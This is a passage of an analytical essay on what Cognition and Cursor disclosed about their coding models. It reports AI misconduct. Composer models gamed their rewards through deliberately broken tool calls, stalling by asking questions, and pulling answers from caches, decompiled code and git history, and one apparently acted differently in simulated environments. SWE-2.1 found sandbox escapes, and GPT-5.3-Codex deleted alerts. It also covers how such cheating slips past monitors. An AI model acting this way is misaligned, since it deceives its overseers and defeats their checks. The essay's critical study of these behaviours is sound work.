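In July 2026 Cognition finally named a base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Pan and colleagues note that Moonshot had already trained this model with a lot of reinforcement learning, and they take their large gains as evidence against a "post-training ceiling". They also describe an automated pipeline that ran each training task to check that it worked, removed tasks that taught the model little, and hardened the rest against reward hacking.

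They are most generous with the mathematics. One of their problems was entropy collapse, in which a model stops exploring and its reward levels off within a few hundred steps. Suppose that the model is choosing between three tokens with raw scores *x*₁ > *x*₂ ≫ *x*₃ and probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. When it picks the unlikely third token, training changes the three scores in proportion to

*Â* × (−*p*₁, −*p*₂, *p*₁ + *p*₂)

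where *Â* is positive if the attempt went better than expected and negative if it went worse. Unlikely tokens tend to come from attempts that have already gone wrong, so *Â* is usually negative and the signs flip. With probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, the scores change in the ratio +0.60, +0.39 and −0.99. The model rightly learns to avoid token 3. But it also comes to favor token 1 over token 2, although it has learned nothing about which of those is better. When this happens often enough, the model becomes sure of itself for no good reason. Cognition's remedy was top-p sampling, which stops the model from drawing the least likely tokens at all.

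The safety results got much less space. Cognition's X post about human-rights refusals also claims that the trustworthiness training brought SWE-1.7 level with American models. In a follow-up, Cognition (2026) argued that such tests have to be run in the harness where a coding agent writes code. In its one example, a request involving surveillance, Kimi K2.7 complied in all 8 samples, while SWE-1.7 refused in all 8 and pointed out the civil-rights and privacy problems.

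The test is well designed because it compares the model before and after Cognition's training in a realistic setting, but it includes only eight trials of SWE-1.7. If SWE-1.7 complied with probability *r* on each independent trial, the chance of eight refusals in a row would be (1 − *r*)⁸, which stays above 5% until *r* reaches about 31%. The result shows that SWE-1.7 differs sharply from its base on this request, but not that it reliably refuses. For the broader claim, the text of the posts doesn't give the number of tasks, which American models were compared, or SWE-1.7's own score.

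The test shows that retraining changed how Cognition's base model responded to a harmful request, as Cognition intended. Retraining could also weaken a base model's refusals by accident, and a company would have to run a similar test to find out.

### SWE-2 and what outsiders found in its base

Cognition confirms in its launch post that it built SWE-2 on Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot had trained extensively for agentic coding. Cognition tripled the number of its RL environments and added instructions for the model to follow. It also used earlier versions of SWE-2 to find weaknesses in its verifiers, the programs that score attempts. Human experts looked for such weaknesses for SWE-1.5.

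Cognition set λₑ, the penalty on spending in the reward given earlier, close to the slope of the base model's success rate *S* against its spending *C* at each effort level. A model that maximizes *S* − λₑ*C* keeps spending until another dollar would add less than λₑ to its success rate. When λₑ equals the slope, the model has no reason to spend more or less than before, so training can raise success at every effort level without reducing the differences between levels.

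At medium effort the model starts work quickly, while at high and max it plans more, explores more of the code and verifies more thoroughly. Checking that a folder is safe to delete costs money, and the reward makes up for that expense only if the verifier would have detected the damage. A risk test at max effort might therefore reveal little about how the model behaves at medium.

Cognition reports from internal testing that SWE-2 writes better tests and checks a user's theories instead of just agreeing with them. The company concludes that customers get "a model whose conclusions you can trust". That is a strong claim to base on internal observations without an error rate.

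Cognition also praises SWE-2's "resourcefulness, within the user's boundaries". In one case, SWE-2 needed an integration that was unavailable, so it pieced the data together from the history of a Slack channel it could already read. That was probably what the user wanted. But people often give software more access than they expect it to use, so being able to read a channel doesn't imply permission to use it for every purpose. GPT-5.3-Codex was also resourceful when it found a key in a log file and deleted the alerts. Customers would want to know how often SWE-2 misjudges the user's boundaries, but Cognition reports only a successful case.

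Because Cognition named Kimi K3 as the base model, customers could at least look up other organizations' tests of it. The British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested it together. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, which uses real vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Leading American models averaged 76.2% with their safeguards off. NIST, the agency that houses the US center, reports that in 41 attempts Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome.

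The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The Decoder reports that its safeguards blocked neither these attempts nor the exploit work. Cognition trained SWE-2 from Kimi K3. It may have added refusal training, as it did for SWE-1.7, but the parts of its post on SWE-2's results and behavior don't mention any.

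### SWE-2.1 and the sandbox that leaked

Cognition published hacking scores for SWE-2 on 24 November 2026, 75 days after launch, in a table that compared it with SWE-2.1. SWE-2 scored 36.1% on ExploitBench, close to the institutes' figure for Kimi K3. SWE-2.1, which Cognition built on the same base, scored 80.0%. Cognition and the institutes may have used different test setups, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. As with SWE-2 Flash, a test of the base model badly understates what the retrained model can do.

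Cognition also reports two figures for ExploitGym, where the model has to capture hidden flags by attacking software. SWE-2.1 captured 44.8% of the flags but only 27.3% through the intended exploit. SWE-2 captured 18.1%, with 12.1% through the intended exploit. If the smaller figure is included in the larger one, SWE-2.1 got about two in five of its flags some other way, and SWE-2 got about one in three. An unintended route isn't always cheating, since the model may have found a different real vulnerability. These figures are the closest Cognition comes to showing how often its models reach a goal in a way the designers didn't plan.

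Cognition reports that it attacked its own sandboxes to find weaknesses, then added a "canary" test that has the model try to escape and alerts researchers if it succeeds. The model still found new vulnerabilities four times during training. Cognition says researchers responded immediately each time.

This is a useful disclosure that few companies would volunteer. The result seems to measure the model's ability to escape more than its inclination to, since escaping was apparently the goal of the test. Cognition doesn't describe the vulnerabilities or what the model could have reached through them. Customers can still learn from the result, because most of them have put much less work into their own sandboxes.

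SWE-2.1 also has safeguards that block a narrow set of very harmful activities. Cognition describes them without reporting how many attacks they catch or how often they block legitimate work, whereas OpenAI published both kinds of error for its monitor. A second version, SWE-2.1 Cyber, has looser safeguards and runs the normal scans in Cognition's security product.

### The releases side by side

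The table leaves out the small models. Where it marks something as missing, this refers only to the launch posts as of 4 December 2026. For SWE-1.7, it refers only to the overview and results sections of the post, and for SWE-2, only to the results and behavior sections.

| Model | Base model named? | Training data described? | Behavior problems reported | Risk evaluation published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
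| SWE-1 | No | No, beyond the shared timeline | Overfit to Cascade users | No |
| SWE-1.5 | No, only "open-source" | Partly: hand-built tasks modeled on product use | More failed tool calls in other harnesses | No |
| SWE-1.6 preview | No, same base as SWE-1.5 | No, beyond more and better environments | Overthinking, loops, too many shell commands | No |
| SWE-1.6 | No, same base | No | Same faults, less often | No |
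| SWE-1.7 | Kimi K2.7 | Partly: how Cognition filtered and hardened tasks | Too much exploring on simple tasks, reported with SWE-2 | A little, on X |
| SWE-2 | Kimi K3 | Partly: more environments, harder verifiers | None | Not at launch; hacking scores 75 days later |
| SWE-2.1 | Kimi K3 | Partly: broad subject areas | Four new sandbox vulnerabilities found in training | Hacking scores and an escape test |

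### The ten questions for SWE-2

These answers draw on the same parts of the SWE-2 post, along with what Cognition published later about the model.

1. **Version and harness:** Partly answered. Cognition names the effort levels and the Devin products that run the model, but it reported no risk test at launch to match them with.
2. **Starting point and training data:** Half answered. The base is clear. Cognition's summary of the data covers the number of environments and not whose code is in them.
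3. **Dangerous capabilities:** Answered late, and only for hacking.
4. **A result that would have changed the release:** Not answered. Even for SWE-2.1, Cognition explains why it added safeguards without giving a score that would require them.
5. **Planted instructions:** Not answered. The bank would have to run its own attacks, and a model that digs through old Slack messages for data will read plenty of text that its user didn't write.
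6. **Deleted or overwritten work:** Not answered.
7. **Cheating:** Cognition describes how it tries to prevent cheating in training. The ExploitGym gap is the only number that bears on the result, and it comes from hacking tasks.
8. **Honest final messages:** Cognition says that SWE-2 gathers evidence and rechecks its conclusions when challenged. It gives no rate, and a user who trusts the first message won't challenge it.
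9. **What stands between a bad decision and damage:** Partly answered for the products, though not with failure rates. Devin runs on virtual machines, and the SWE-1.6 posts show that Windsurf asked users to approve commands. Cognition's pages on security, acceptable use and data processing, which fell outside the search described earlier, may add more.
10. **Outside testers:** Cognition names none for SWE-2. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before Cognition changed it.

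## Cursor's Composer 1 to Composer 2: an unnamed base model and a detailed technical report

Cursor released Composer 1 on 29 October 2025, the same month Cognition released SWE-1.5. Cognition had said that its model started from an open-source one, but Cursor disclosed less about Composer's origin. It described Composer as a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, and said it had specialized the model through reinforcement learning. It didn't say whether it had trained the underlying model itself or used someone else's.

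In an online discussion of Cursor's launch post, a user named cwyers called the lack of transparency "wild" and raised this question. The user also objected to the scores. Cursor had used its own unreleased benchmark, sorted rival models into classes and shown only the best score in each class. Cursor acknowledged in a footnote that GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 both did better than Composer.

The post briefly covers behavior. Cursor trained the model to make fewer claims without evidence, which affects whether a programmer can believe the agent's final message, but the post gives no error rate. Cursor also reports that many of its staff had started using Composer for their daily work. That is a sensible check before a release, though Cursor's engineers know their own code well and are probably better than most customers at catching an agent's mistakes.

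Composer 1.5 followed in February 2026. Cursor later described a training run for Composer 2 as its first continued pretraining, so the two earlier models were presumably made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Cursor's technical report names only Composer 2's base model.

### How Kimi K2.5 came to light

Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) credits the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run, which provides a far stronger base". A specialist might have wondered which model Cursor had started from, but most readers would have assumed that the base was Cursor's own.

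Less than a day after Composer 2 launched, an X user called Fynn found its internal name while experimenting with a setting that controls where Cursor's editor sends requests for OpenAI's models. Çelebi (2026), in *Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI’s Kimi 2.5*, reproduces the post, in which Fynn suggested that Cursor "at least rename the model ID". The name ended in `kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`, which identifies the base model and the training method and includes what looks like a date two days before launch.

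On 20 March Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed that Composer 2 "started from an open-source base". He said the base accounted for about a quarter of the total computing power. According to deepakness's *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*, Robinson named Kimi only after people pressed him. Several Moonshot employees had meanwhile posted that Cursor had never approached them for a license, then deleted their posts.

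But Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor that same day and said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for training and use, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Some people speculated from the deleted posts that Cursor had paid for permission after being caught. The posts could equally mean that Moonshot's staff didn't know about a deal made through Fireworks. The official statement doesn't give the date of the agreement.

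Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base model next time. *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (The Decoder, 2026) suggests that Cursor left out Kimi's name from embarrassment, because naming it would have meant admitting that Cursor couldn't build a frontier model by itself. That is plausible, but it's a guess. The Decoder sees nothing wrong with retraining an open model and objects only to selling it under a new brand without telling anyone.

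Cursor named the base model, Kimi, in its technical report. Rush also names it in *A technical report on Composer 2* and thanks the team behind it. The version of the report dated 26 March cites a web page that Cursor had visited on 24 March, so Cursor finished it after the story broke. A paper this detailed was probably well under way before then, and Cursor may always have meant to name Kimi there. But on 6 April the launch post, which linked to the report, still didn't name Kimi. The bank's security team could easily have read the post without opening the report.

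### What the license required, and who else wanted to know

Moonshot distributes Kimi K2.5 under the permissive MIT license with one added condition, which it first used for Kimi K2. The original condition, quoted by Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to "prominently display" the model's name in the user interface. It also covers derivative works, so it still applies if a company retrains the model.

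As far as anyone knows, Cursor was far below the first limit. SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cursor launches programming-optimized Composer 2 model* (2026) reports just over 1 million daily users. But exceeding either limit is enough, and Çelebi puts Cursor's revenue at more than $2 billion a year. That is about $167 million a month, over eight times the second limit.

It is less clear whether Cursor broke the license. Cursor said it licensed the model through Fireworks, and a commercial agreement can replace the public terms. Moonshot called the arrangement authorized, so the legal question is probably settled. The license condition gave customers little protection anyway, because Moonshot can waive it in a private deal without asking them.

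On 29 April, two US House committees also wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb about their use of Chinese models. The committees asked how the companies had chosen the models and what they had discussed with the Chinese developers, according to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026). The letter to Anysphere focused on Composer 2. *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) names Moonshot as one of the companies publicly implicated in large-scale distillation, or training a model on the outputs of someone else's model.

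These concerns are about security and trade policy rather than how Composer 2 behaves, but they have practical consequences. The committees' final report, described in Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, recommends banning Chinese-developed models from federal information systems and from work on federal contracts. Under such a rule, a contractor whose programmers used a model with an unnamed base could break the law without knowing it. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models.

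### Choosing the base

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* is much better than the launch post. It even includes the scores of the base models that Cursor rejected.

| Base model | Coding knowledge (higher is better) | Error in tracking edits (lower is better) | Error in predicting Cursor's code (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |
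| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |

The first test consists of questions about software libraries. Cursor wrote them from moments when an earlier Composer model had to look something up, but it doesn't disclose whose coding sessions these were. In the second, the model has to reconstruct a file after a long series of edits. For the third, Cursor fed its private codebase to each model and added up −log *p* for every token, where *p* is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next.

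Kimi K2.5 did best on only the first test. DeepSeek V3.2 did best on the other two, and its error in predicting Cursor's code was about 15% lower. Cursor says it chose Kimi for its generally strong performance and its efficiency on Cursor's infrastructure, and doesn't list safety as a reason.

Cursor ignored benchmarks of how well the base models worked as coding agents because it had found them less useful for predicting the final result. Such abilities "can drastically change during the RL stage". This is a good argument, and it should also apply to dangerous abilities such as hacking, so a company that accepts it has little reason to trust a base model's hacking scores.

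### The training algorithm

Cursor's reinforcement learning is a variant of a widely used method called GRPO. Each of the model's attempts at a problem gets an "advantage" that depends on how its reward compares with those of the other attempts. In standard GRPO, the advantage of attempt *i* is

*Âᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − mean(*R*)) / std(*R*)

where *R* is the reward and std is the standard deviation within the group. Cursor leaves out the division.

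Suppose four attempts all solve the problem, but one loses 0.02 for an untidy comment, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.98. Standard GRPO gives the untidy attempt an advantage of −1.73. If that attempt had failed completely and received 0, its advantage would also be −1.73, so the model would learn to avoid untidy comments just as strongly as broken code. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the two advantages are −0.015 and −0.75, which is much closer to what a programmer would want.

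The report is just as exact about the penalty for drifting away from a reference version of the model. To estimate the drift, Cursor compares the probabilities that the two versions give to the same output. If *r* is the ratio between them, many programs use the estimate (*r* − 1) − log *r*, but Cursor uses −log *r*. For an output with a ratio of 1,000, the first formula gives about 992 and the second about −7, so one extreme sample can outweigh the rest under the first formula.

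Cursor also reports that training improved both the model's average score and its best score over several attempts. It concludes that the model learned to reach new solutions and became more reliable at reaching old ones.

As with SWE-2, the model loses some reward when it checks before acting, a side effect of the length penalty that Cursor doesn't discuss. The penalty counts almost everything the agent does, including the tool output it reads and the words in its final message. The effect is largest on short tasks such as "clean the folder", because early effort is penalized most. With the illustrative values *k* = 1 and *q* = ½, the penalty for the first unit of effort is about eight times the penalty for the hundredth.

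During training, Cursor watched for odd habits and sometimes added rewards to correct them. It found the model writing long chains of thought in code comments and defaulting to the terminal for everything. Cognition's SWE-1.6 also overused the terminal, which left users with many commands to approve. Since two companies had this problem with different models, the training method is probably more responsible than either base model.

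### Isolation during training

The most useful part of the report for a security team describes where the agent runs. During training, each copy of the agent gets its own Firecracker virtual machine, a small simulated computer that keeps its programs separate from those on other virtual machines. Cursor built the underlying platform, Anyrun, to run untrusted code. A single cluster manages hundreds of thousands of these machines and can start more than 500 per second.

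Anygress, the proxy for internet traffic, applies detailed rules to requests and removes sensitive headers, which can carry passwords or access keys. Many companies route traffic through a similar proxy by changing a setting inside the machine, but a program can ignore that setting. Anygress redirects traffic at the network level and installs its own trusted certificate. Cursor did this to make the training environment more realistic, but it should also make the proxy harder for an agent to bypass.

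Anyrun also powers Cursor's cloud agents, so customers who use them get some benefit from the same engineering. The report doesn't specify which traffic rules apply to those agents. It also doesn't describe what protects a programmer who runs Composer 2 on a laptop, where the agent may be able to reach years of work and stored credentials.

Cursor gives no figures for how often the isolation fails. Cognition later disclosed that its model had found four new ways out of its sandboxes during training. Cursor's report doesn't make clear whether Cursor had no such incidents or didn't test for them.

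### A "code-dominated data mix"

Cursor wrote very little about its training data, compared with several paragraphs on the arithmetic it used in training. The continued pretraining used "a large code-dominated data mix". The reinforcement learning used problems that reflect the most common uses of the product, with harder problems appearing more often later in training. Cursor includes a chart of the task categories in the report but doesn't state where the pretraining code came from, under what licenses, or whether any of it belonged to customers.

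According to The Decoder, Sanger told Bloomberg that Cursor had trained Composer 2 exclusively on code and that it wouldn't be able to write poems. This can't be true of all the model's training, because Cursor calls its base model, Kimi K2.5, "a strong general-purpose model". Further training on code may have weakened its other knowledge without removing it. OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on virology for this reason. Anyone who took Sanger literally might conclude that Composer 2 didn't need such a test.

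### Five evaluations without scores

Cursor supplements its main benchmark with five tests of how the model behaves:

- **Intent:** how it handles ambiguous requests.
- **Instruction following:** how well it obeys the user, the system prompt and any project rules.
- **Eager editing:** whether it leaves the code alone when the user only asked a question.
- **Code quality:** how good its code and comments are.
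- **Interruption:** how it copes when the user stops it midway or gives feedback.

Cursor chose examples that bring out each of the five behaviors and wrote scoring criteria for them. The tests for eager editing and interruption are about whether a person stays in control of the agent, which is close to what a security team wants to know. Cursor publishes Composer 2's coding scores to one decimal place, but it publishes no scores or sample tasks for the five behaviors.

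A search on 4 December 2026 of the report's 26 March version, including the appendices, found no risk evaluation. Cursor reports no tests of prompt injection, destructive actions, help with cyberattacks or refusals of harmful requests. The word "safety" appears once, in a note explaining the benchmark scores of two competing models. OpenAI's safety filters had blocked GPT-5.4 from attempting five tasks and GPT-5.3-Codex from attempting three, and Cursor scored these as zero. The filters may well have been too strict, since the tasks came from an ordinary public benchmark.

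The launch posts for Composer 1 and Composer 2 and Rush's summary contain no risk evaluation either. The search didn't cover the launch post for Composer 1.5 or Cursor's product documentation, security and legal pages. Outside researchers couldn't easily evaluate Composer 2's risks themselves. VentureBeat's *Cursor's new coding model Composer 2 is here* found no sign in the launch materials that the model was available outside Cursor's own product.

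### Training on live users

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor keeps training Composer on its users' work. The post doesn't mention Kimi. Cursor published it on 26 March, according to *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* (2026).

The process works in a loop:

1. Cursor gives users the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model, and software in the editor records how they respond.
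2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions and converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. It uses the rewards to adjust all of the model's parameters.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through its tests, including CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint and starts again.

One round takes about five hours. Cursor releases the new checkpoints through Auto, the setting where Cursor picks the model for the user. The post doesn't make clear whether people who select Composer by name get the same checkpoints.

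Simulated training can reproduce a computer quite well, but the person giving instructions is much harder to simulate. Training on live sessions avoids that problem. Cursor tested this on Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions and comparing the results. The agent's edits survived in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, though Cursor has enough users to detect small effects.

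They don't list everything that Cursor collects. The tokens are what the model reads and writes during use, so they presumably include users' requests and the code the agent opened. To measure whether an edit survives, Cursor also needs some record of the code after the agent finishes. A bank would want to know whether it can opt out. The post doesn't address this, but Cursor's privacy documents may.

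Jackson and colleagues describe two ways the model cheated in training. In one, Composer learned to make broken tool calls deliberately when it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded examples with broken calls and so never penalized them. In a simplified version, success scores +1, failure scores −1 and a broken call scores 0. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, an honest attempt scores 2*p* − 1 on average, so a broken call scores higher whenever *p* is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

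In the other case, Composer put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since Cursor didn't penalize it for code it never wrote. The problem was harder to see because a good agent also asks about unclear requests. Without a fix, the model would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

Both examples would fit well in a system card. They show what kind of cheating to expect, but not how often it happened or how many users received the affected checkpoints.

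Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and complain when it isn't. The researchers argue that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be a better model.

The argument works for problems that users notice quickly. Cursor usually gets feedback within an hour of an edit. A broken button will annoy someone in that time, but a security hole may go unnoticed for a year, and until then Cursor would count the faulty code as an edit that survived. A false claim that all the tests passed could also keep a user from sending a dissatisfied message, at least until they check. Many of the bank's worries concern problems that users can't see, so the reward doesn't capture them.

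A five-hour cycle running at full speed produces up to 33 new checkpoints a week. If Cursor ran it on Composer 2 from launch day, the benchmark scores in the 26 March version of the report could already have been dozens of checkpoints out of date.

Each update is probably small, and Cursor checks for regressions before releasing it. But small losses can add up if Cursor compares each checkpoint only with the one before. A drop of 0.1 percentage points in resistance to planted instructions would be almost impossible to detect, but forty in a row would lower it by four points in a little over eight days. CursorBench, the only test that Jackson and colleagues name, measures coding performance, so its scores could rise throughout that period even as resistance fell.

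Cursor is also looking into versions of Composer for particular organizations. A single document might then not describe the model a given customer uses, even on the day it is published.

Testing can still be useful. Cursor already runs a fixed copy of its editor and servers for each evaluation during training, so that the test matches what users see. It could presumably use the same setup to repeat a risk test on new checkpoints. Readers would need the date and checkpoint name for a result to be of much use.

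### Openness about engineering and openness about risk

The ten questions from the frontier developers' cards distinguish between the two kinds of openness. The answers below are based on the documents searched above and the post on real-time RL.

| Question | Answer for Composer 2 |
|---|---|
| Version and harness | Harness described in detail; model can change after launch |
| Starting point and training data | Base named after launch; data barely described |
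| Dangerous capabilities | No tests reported |
| A result that would have changed the release | Only "significant regressions" in later checkpoints |
| Planted instructions | No tests reported |
| Deleted or overwritten work | No tests reported; eager-editing score unpublished |
| Cheating | Two examples for Composer, no rate |
| Honest final messages | No tests reported |
| Barriers to damage | Strong detail on training machines, no failure rates |
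| Outside testers | None named |

Cursor is more open about its engineering than most companies in its position. Other researchers can learn from its algorithm, its number formats and its reasons for picking Kimi K2.5. Some of what it disclosed also helps outsiders assess risk. For example, a security team can ask informed questions about Anygress only because Cursor described it.

But knowing how a company trained a model isn't enough to know what the model will do. The bank could read every equation in the report and still not know whether Composer 2 follows an instruction hidden in a code comment. To find out, someone has to plant the instruction and count how often the agent follows it.

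Cursor also has different incentives for publishing technical and safety information. A good technical report impresses customers and helps recruit researchers. A prompt-injection score might do neither, particularly if competitors don't publish theirs. Cursor could fairly reply that nobody expects a research paper to double as a safety report, and that it never called this one a system card. But it had already built tests for eager editing and interruption, and its defense would be stronger if it had published the risk results somewhere else that customers could easily find.

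## Composer 2.5: reward hacking reported, and whether the base model's safety tests carry over

Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May 2026, two months after Composer 2. Both models are built on Kimi K2.5, which Cursor this time named in the launch post. The post also describes two ways Composer 2.5 cheated during training but contains no risk evaluation.

Any safety tests that others ran on the base model are useful evidence about Composer 2.5 only if they covered the right risks and their results still hold after Cursor's training.

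### Harder tasks and more precise corrections

During reinforcement learning, Composer learned to solve most of its training problems. A model learns very little from a problem it always solves, because no attempt scores better than the others. Cursor therefore picked harder tasks as training went on and created new ones. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, though it doesn't give the number for either model.

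One source of new tasks was "feature deletion", which has two stages:

1. An agent gets a real codebase with a large set of tests. It deletes code so that a particular feature disappears while everything else still works.
2. Composer gets the damaged codebase and has to rebuild the feature. The tests for that feature determine the reward.

This is a clever way to get training problems, because any well-tested codebase can supply them and a computer can check the answers. The weakness is that the missing code used to exist, so traces of it may remain elsewhere on the machine.

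Cursor has also used earlier versions of Composer to set up training environments and check that they run, according to its product page. This saves a lot of human work, but an earlier version might miss leftovers that a later one learns to exploit.

The other main change concerns feedback. An attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the reward comes at the end. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and then solves the task, that one bad call among hundreds barely affects the reward. In a method like GRPO, the bad call even gets some of the credit for the success, because every action in an attempt shares the same advantage.

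Cursor deals with this by correcting the model at the point of the mistake:

1. It writes a short hint, such as a reminder of which tools are available, and inserts it just before the faulty message.
2. It records the probabilities that the model gives to its next tokens with the hint in view. The model with the hint is the "teacher".
3. It takes the hint away and trains the model, now the "student", towards the teacher's probabilities for that message only.

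The training reduces a measure of distance called the KL divergence. If the student gives option *j* the probability *pⱼ* and the teacher gives it *qⱼ*, a common form is

Σⱼ *pⱼ* log(*pⱼ* / *qⱼ*)

If the student calls the missing tool 30% of the time, the teacher does so 2% of the time, and all other choices count as one option, the distance between them is about 0.58. It falls to zero when the two agree. The student ends up behaving as if it had been given the hint.

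Cursor applied the method to a variety of behaviors, "from coding style to model communication". Cursor could presumably also use it to teach a model to leave a user's edits alone or to ignore instructions planted in a file, but it doesn't report using the method for either.

### Two ways around the task

In the first case Cursor reports, the model found a cache left by a Python type checker, a program that looks for mismatched data types. The model worked out the file format and recovered the signature of a deleted function, meaning its name and the inputs it takes. In the second, it found compiled Java code and converted it back into readable form to reconstruct another developer's programming interface.

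Cursor wanted the model to rebuild the code, but the model found part of the answer instead. A stuck programmer might try both tricks, and a signature is much less than a working function. The Java trick could still cause trouble for a customer, though, because many commercial software licenses forbid this kind of reverse engineering.

Training on harder tasks can reinforce cheating more strongly. Suppose the model attempts a very hard problem eight times. Seven honest attempts score 0, and one that cheats scores 1. Under the formula Cursor used for Composer 2, each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, which here is 0.125. The cheating attempt gets +0.875 and each honest attempt gets −0.125. If all eight attempts had scored 1, with one of them cheating, every advantage would be zero. So training reinforces cheating most on problems the model can't yet solve honestly,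 and Cursor was deliberately looking for harder problems.

Cursor noticed the cheating with "agentic monitoring tools", presumably AI agents that read the records of training attempts. It doesn't report how much cheating these tools miss, which matters because Cursor describes the workarounds as "increasingly sophisticated". If Cursor penalized the cheats it caught, the remaining ones would tend to be harder to spot.

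The post also leaves out how many attempts involved cheating, how many of those earned a reward, and whether Cursor removed the leftover files or retrained the model. Cursor says it "diagnosed" the problems, which doesn't necessarily mean it fixed them.

Other developers have given more detail. Poolside, another company that trains coding models, reports both the size and the cause of one case of reward hacking in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. The SWE-Bench Pro score of its Laguna M.1 model jumped 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. Poolside became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump. It found that the task files still contained their git history, the record of changes to the code, and that the agent had retrieved the reference solution from it.

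Moonshot was more precise about a reward hack in the training of Kimi K2.5 itself. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi Team describes training the model to split a job among helper agents. A reward for creating helpers gave the model a reason to create lots of them with no useful work to do. Moonshot's full reward was

λ₁*r*_parallel + λ₂*r*_finish + *r*_perf

The first term rewards creating helpers, the second rewards subtasks that the helpers finish, and the third rewards success on the whole job. Moonshot added the second term to discourage pointless helpers. It also reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end only success on the whole job counted. Moonshot doesn't give a rate either, but readers can judge whether the fix makes sense.

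### Whether the habit survived

Cursor later published evidence that the released model still looks for existing answers. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post by Jain on Cursor's website, shows Composer 2.5 finding a bug's fix in the git history and applying it. The model's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 74.7% to 54.0% when Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the largest drop of any model in the study on that benchmark. When Superconductor, a company that ranks coding agents, blocked access to solutions through git, Composer 2.5 fell from 8th place to 16th.

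The 20.7-point drop isn't a cheating rate, because the restrictions may also have removed some legitimate help. Jain measured a rate for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 by having an AI auditor read 731 of its attempts. Cursor therefore has a tool for counting this kind of cheating, but the post gives no rate for its own model, Composer 2.5.

Moonshot's score for Kimi K2.5 on the same benchmark was 50.7%. Composer 2.5 scored 24.0 points higher in the standard setup, but only 3.3 points higher with the answers sealed off. Moonshot used a different harness, and Kimi K2.5 may have found some answers too, so the real improvement could be larger than 3.3 points. Still, part of the 24.0-point lead may reflect a better ability to find the answers rather than better programming.

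It is harder to say what this means for the bank, because fixes for its private code usually won't be published online, and looking through a project's history is normally good practice. But a model that has learned to find the easiest route to passing tests might take other shortcuts when no published fix exists. Jain also found that attempts to cheat increased when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping, an instruction a customer might well give an agent before leaving it to run overnight.

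Composer can also sometimes detect that it is in a simulation. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model behaves differently in fake environments and tries out tricks there to get a better reward. If its worst behavior is limited to training, customers may not encounter it. But a safety test is also a fake environment, so a good result might only mean that the model detected the test.

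### No system card

On launch day, the newsletter review *Model Drop* (2026) noted that Composer 2.5 came without a system card. A copy of Cursor's product page from 7 August lists the launch post and the technical report on Composer 2, but no card. A web search on 4 December 2026 found none, but it didn't cover Cursor's documentation, trust pages or changelog, so a card could exist there.

The same review calls the model's safety posture "permissive by default" but gives no test results, so it's best to treat this as one user's impression.

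The launch post does better on the ten questions than the Composer 2 post because it names the base model from the start and gives examples of cheating. It adds nothing about planted instructions, deleted work or false final messages.

### What testers know about the Kimi models

Cursor could plausibly argue that tests of Kimi K2.5 make new ones unnecessary, though its launch post doesn't do so. Moonshot built a general model, and Cursor trained it for a narrower job and sells the result only inside its own product. If someone had already tested the base model thoroughly, repeating every test would waste money.

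OpenAI did something like this with GPT-5-Codex's biology rating, but it had built both models and still ran new tests after the extra training. NVIDIA, which hosts documentation for Kimi K2.5, also says that fine-tuned models need "additional testing using use-case-specific data" to be deployed safely. The wording is probably standard, but the advice is sensible.

Moonshot's report on Kimi K2.5 is a poor substitute for a system card. It covers evaluations of reasoning, coding, agentic tasks, image and video understanding, and the use of a computer's graphical interface. The closest thing to a risk test is CyberGym, which Moonshot counts as a coding evaluation. In CyberGym, the model gets a rough description of a known vulnerability in real open-source software and has to find it. Kimi K2.5 scored 41.3, compared with 50.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 39.9 for Gemini 3 Pro and 17.3 for DeepSeek V3.2.

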